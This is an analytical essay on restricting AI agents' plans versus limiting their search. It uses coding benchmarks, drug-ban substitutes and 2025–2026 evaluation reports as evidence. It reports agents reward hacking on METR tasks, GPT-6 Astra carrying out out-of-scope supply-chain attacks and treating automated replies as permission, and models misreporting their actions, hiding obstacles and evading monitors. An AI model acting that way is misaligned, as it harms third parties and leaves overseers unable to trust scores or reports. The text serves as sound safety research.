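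The experiment was too small to show that the ban barely lowers scores. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the results with and without running code were equivalent, meaning within five points of each other. Only Codex on one set of problems passed, so developers should allow for a loss of several points.

The ban also reduced Claude Code's token use by 62% and its running time by 54%. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text, so a developer could run the restricted agent about two and a half times for the price of one unrestricted attempt. If the developer had a good way to choose among the attempts, the extra ones might recover the lost points. With Codex, however, the ban saved few tokens or none.

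Running code helped so little partly because the commercial agents could often manage without it. They found the right file more than 95% of the time under the ban, and completed between 54% and 66% of the problems with a single edit. The tests the agents chose to run were also a poor guide to whether a fix worked. Of the fixes that failed the official tests, between 81% and 100% had passed the agents' chosen tests.

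Losing better information would probably reduce capability more, as it did when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in ImpossibleBench. How much a restriction reduces capability depends on how much the agent would have learned from the forbidden action, and how often the agent uses that action is a poor guide to how much it learns.

### Limits on attempts and budgets

Lin and colleagues' budgets were meant to limit how often an agent could test and revise its work. They are the closest thing in the experiment to a limit on search, so they allow a rough comparison between restricting plans and limiting search on the same agent. But the budgets were only instructions, and Claude Code tried to run tests more than six times per problem when told it could run one. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how a real limit would affect capability.

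Codex came much closer to obeying the limits, averaging about 1.2 attempts with a budget of one, 2.5 with a budget of three and 3.3 without a limit. Its score fell by four points with the smallest budget and by half a point under the complete ban. Lin and colleagues suggest that a little feedback may not be enough to revise effectively. On these figures, limiting the search lowered the score more than the ban did, as Google DeepMind's researchers would expect. But a difference of a few problems per hundred could be chance, and a satisficer or quantilizer might perform quite differently.

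OpenCode did best with a budget of one. Lin and colleagues say that without a limit, test output filled the model's limited memory, so it often failed to submit any fix. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own counts, OpenCode attempted about 13 test runs per problem with a budget of one and about 11 without a limit on one set of problems. Another part of the instruction, such as the prompt to think about costs, may have helped.

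Other evidence suggests that developers can often cut a search short with little loss of capability. Lin and colleagues cite work by Peng and colleagues in which limiting the number of turns reduced costs by 24% to 68% with minimal effect on the share of problems solved. In the original tests of SWE-agent, each problem had a budget of $4. The median successful run cost $1.21, and 93% of successful runs finished before using up the budget, compared with 69% of all runs. Runs that finished within the budget were therefore about six times as likely to succeed as those that exhausted it.

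The designers concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help much. The figures only partly support this, because hard problems take longer and fail more often whatever the budget. Extra time also helps a model more if it recovers well from mistakes, which GPT-4 Turbo did not. A limit that reduced capability only slightly in 2024 could reduce it much more for a model that can work productively for hours.

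When extra search stops helping, it is often because the system can't tell which result is best. Generating more candidate fixes for a bug, for example, can't make up for a test that rejects the correct one. Agentless wrote tests intended to reproduce the reported bug and used them to choose among its candidate fixes. It produced such a test for 213 of the 300 problems, but only 94 of these tests confirmed that the bug was gone when the researchers applied the project's real fix.

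The usefulness of a search depends on the variety of its candidates as well as their number. Agentless solved 88 problems when it drew all 40 candidate fixes from one guess about which lines to change, and 96 when it drew ten from each of four guesses. A developer who must limit the number of candidates for safety may be able to recover some capability by making them more varied.

Unlimited search does not guarantee success either. In the experiment on Linux crashes, all three agents stayed at around 15% on one of the two measures of success, even with no limit on spending or calls to the model. The researchers suggest that much further improvement may require a fundamentally different approach.

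Very heavy search may still be worthwhile on other problems. When *SWE-bench Goes Live!* appeared, the best systems on SWE-bench Verified solved more than 60% of the problems, often after many attempts at each, while OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% with a more modest setup. That gap is much larger than the losses from any of the limits above, but the leading systems also differed in their models and design, so nobody can attribute all of it to search.

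### What benchmarks with known answers leave out

Every problem in these benchmarks comes from a bug or request that human programmers have already dealt with. Each therefore has a good plan that people can understand and that uses ordinary programming steps, so a whitelist of such steps will usually allow it. The results can show how much restricting plans reduces capability on this kind of work, but they may greatly understate the reduction where the best plan is one nobody has thought of.

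The problems that agents solve also tend to be small. On the fresh problems in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, the strongest combination solved 48% when the human fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, under 10% when it changed three or more files, and none when it changed seven or more. A workflow that finds a few suspicious lines and rewrites them suits small problems well, but redesigning a large program might require an order of work that the workflow's designers did not anticipate.

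Tests on familiar problems could also understate how much a restriction reduces capability, because a model that learned about a project in training has less need to explore it. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.3% of the fresh problems. Xia and colleagues found that 4.3% of the reports in SWE-bench Lite contained the exact fix. Lin and colleagues checked for memorized answers by comparing the fixes that agents wrote with and without the ban. Only 1% were identical for Codex and 24% for Claude Code, so the agents were probably not just reproducing memorized fixes. They may still have learned enough about the projects in training to write fixes without running the code.

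The scoring also understates the capability lost to a milder search. A fix either passes the official tests or fails, so a satisficer loses no points by stopping at the first correct fix. If the task were to design a faster algorithm or a better drug, stopping early could forgo valuable improvements.

A quantilizer that used human fixes as its base distribution would have the same advantage as a whitelist, because the benchmark contains only problems that people have solved. To measure how much either limit reduces a system's ability to find original plans, researchers would need tasks whose best known answer can be improved, and a score that keeps rising as systems find better answers.

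## Observations of people under rules and of AI agents at work

People who profit from a practice look for ways to continue it after a ban, so lawmakers have long had to deal with options they did not foresee. Yudkowsky observes that when a law forbids a lucrative practice, businesses very often move to a similar one that barely complies with the letter of the law. He offers this as imperfect support for the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. Synthetic drugs are a useful case because chemists can identify exactly what replaced a forbidden product.

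### Drug bans and the substitutes that followed

In January 2009 Germany banned several synthetic cannabinoids, chemicals that act on the same receptors as cannabis. One was JWH-018, an ingredient of the herbal mixtures that shops sold as "Spice". Lindigkeit, Boehme and colleagues (2009) report in *Spice* that a second generation of products flooded the market four weeks later. The new ingredient was JWH-073, which has a side chain one carbon atom shorter. The researchers concluded that the makers had probably anticipated the ban and had replacements ready.

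The EU's drugs agency recorded 24 new psychoactive substances in 2009 and 101 in 2014, or about two a week. The yearly number fell to 26 in 2023 and rose to 47 in 2024. According to the agency's *European Drug Report 2025*, it was monitoring more than 1,000 substances in 2024. Not every new drug was a response to a ban, and the counts depend on how thoroughly laboratories look for them. But a law that names substances one at a time can't keep up when two new ones appear each week.

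Governments also tried banning whole classes of drugs, defined by molecular structure. In April 2010 the UK banned the stimulant mephedrone and a broad group of related chemicals, the cathinones. Sellers soon promoted naphyrone, which fell outside the definition, and the government banned it 14 weeks after the first ban. Brandt, Sumnall and colleagues (2010), in *Second Generation Mephedrone*, bought supposedly legal replacements online and found that most contained cathinones already covered by the April ban. Some suppliers had apparently found no substitute and relabelled the banned product.

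In February 2018 the United States banned variants of the opioid fentanyl as a class. The US Government Accountability Office (2021), in *Synthetic Opioids*, found that law-enforcement encounters with these variants fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. China's class ban in May 2019 may explain part of the fall. Neither ban covered the nitazenes, opioids with a different structure that act on the same receptors. Six of the seven new opioids that European countries reported in 2023 were nitazenes. Small changes to the fentanyl molecule no longer evaded the law, so the nearest legal substitute was now a chemically distant drug with much the same effect.

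The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, comes closer to a whitelist. It bans supplying any substance that affects the mind by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and a few other categories. A seller therefore gains nothing by altering a molecule if the new version still has the desired effect.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reported that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling such drugs. The share of adults in England and Wales who had used them in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%, although it had already fallen from 0.9% to 0.7% the year before. Some of the trade moved to street dealers, who ignored the law instead of looking for a gap in it.

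The general ban also threatened activities that nobody wanted to stop. Medical scientists warned that the original bill could obstruct their research, and the government added an exemption. Its advisers had to decide whether the Act covered alkyl nitrites, or "poppers". They concluded that it did not, because these drugs affect the brain only indirectly. Defining the ban by effect made it much harder to evade, but people still had to settle doubtful cases.

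Drug sellers differ from an AI planner in ways that limit the comparison. Many sellers compete, and once one finds a substitute, the rest can copy it. They look for legal products because they fear punishment, but they can also decide to risk it. A program without permission to write to a file cannot decide to write to it anyway, unless it finds a flaw in the permission system.

Regulators could also have found these substitutes in published research. JWH-073 came from the work of the chemist John W. Huffman, and Swiss researchers had described nitazenes in the 1950s. The drug bans are therefore good evidence that people quickly exploit gaps in a list, but weak evidence about options that no human could have foreseen. They also don't test a milder search, because a government can't make chemists consider fewer molecules.

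### How often agents cheat

AI agents exploit gaps too, and evaluators have begun to count how often. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, describes agents that obtained impossibly high scores without solving the task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI-research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run.

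One possible reason for the gap is that o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. That would fit the controlled experiments by Zhong and colleagues, in which hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

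METR tried several extra instructions on one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the instructions said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. It seemed to understand the task. When asked ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

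METR paid people for high scores on its tasks, so they had a reason to cheat, but it knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do that. Even so, the contrast with the models is a reason not to generalize from drug sellers, because whether someone searches for a gap in the rules depends on who they are as well as on the rules and the reward.

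These counts probably miss some cheating. METR tested its two detection methods on runs by an older Claude model. A check of unusually high scores found three cases and an automated monitor found four, with two in common. If the methods worked independently, this overlap would suggest about six cases, one more than the five they found together. The true number could be higher, since blatant cheating is easier for both methods to catch.

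Developers could train the model with a penalty whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but METR warns that this rewards cheating the monitor can't detect. The penalty then works like one of the patches in Yudkowsky's happiness story, with undetected cheating as the nearest unblocked strategy. METR suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring function instead, which it expects to be more robust but more difficult. This removes the benefit of exploiting that flaw, whether or not a monitor would have noticed.

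### A capability score that depends on cheating

A year later, METR (2026) could not reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software.

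| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the evaluation before publication, although METR says this did not lead it to change any of its conclusions.

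The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Users lose nothing from a ban on cheating, because the forbidden plans did not do the work that the tasks were meant to measure. The ban appears to destroy most of Sol's capability only if one accepts every high score.

The lowest estimate may be too low. METR's standard method counts a run as a failure when Sol cheats, but Sol might have solved the task if it had been unable to cheat. Leaving those runs out doesn't show whether it would have, and it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. To find out, METR would need to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again. An effective restriction could then raise Sol's measured capability.

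Sol was not an isolated case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

### Acting outside the authorized scope

An agent that exceeds its authority can affect other people, whereas a model that cheats on a test may harm only the score. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted on real systems outside their test environments. In AISI's case, this happened during an exercise of 122 runs whose instructions did not spell out how agents could use the internet.

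AISI has since measured this tendency in a simulation with no access to real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI measured how often each model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against a target outside the authorized scope. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

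AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI normally uses to block such activity, so the test measured how well the models respected a written boundary without one of the usual technical barriers. AISI then made the instructions more explicit, restricting the agents to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. The models' results could be quite different with the classifiers on.

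Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Zhong and colleagues found that an option to ask for help greatly reduced cheating by some models, but in that study the agent could stop and hand over the task. Asking for permission gives little protection if the agent takes an automatic reply as approval and continues.

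OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a result in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Astra's system card, the document released with the model, also describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior.

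These results can all be true. A model may stay in scope on ordinary coding tasks but leave it when a difficult security challenge offers a tempting route. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a more capable model can have a higher rate of completed attacks even if it is no more willing to try. AISI's main stated limitation is that models may act differently when they notice signs of a simulation. No single rate from these tests can describe how reliably Astra respects limits in general.

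### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but cancelled the launch after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

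NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports another improvement in the model, which Jain said was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. An agent that keeps trying considers more plans, including more outside its authority, so greater persistence could plausibly have contributed to the problem, though OpenAI has not shown that it did. The same training may also have changed how the model interprets its instructions, which would affect its behavior however long it searched.

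OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed only after the company cut off the models' internet access. This is a broad restriction on plans because it does not depend on anyone listing what a model might do online. It presumably also limits what a model can learn about working online, but nobody can measure that loss without an otherwise identical model trained with access.

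In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. As models become able to do this more often, their behavior in tests becomes a weaker guide to their behavior at work.

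### Why incidents cannot rank the two limits

Stronger search may not be the only cause of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra in AISI's test. OpenAI says it changed Astra's training throughout, from the initial data to the grading of its behavior, so the models also differ in what they know and what training rewarded.

Incidents at work also lack a comparison group. After an agent leaves its authorized scope, investigators can't observe how the same agent would have acted that day with fewer permissions or a smaller budget. Even if they identify a barrier that would have stopped the plan it used, they can't tell what it would have tried next.

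The public record also contains many more failures than successes. Suppose one company's agents try to leave their scope 10,000 times and a permission system blocks all but ten attempts. Another company has no such system, and its agents try ten times and succeed every time. Each company has ten incidents to disclose, although the first company's system stopped 99.9% of attempts. It would be even harder to credit a milder search with preventing harm, since an agent that never finds a harmful plan leaves no blocked attempts to count.
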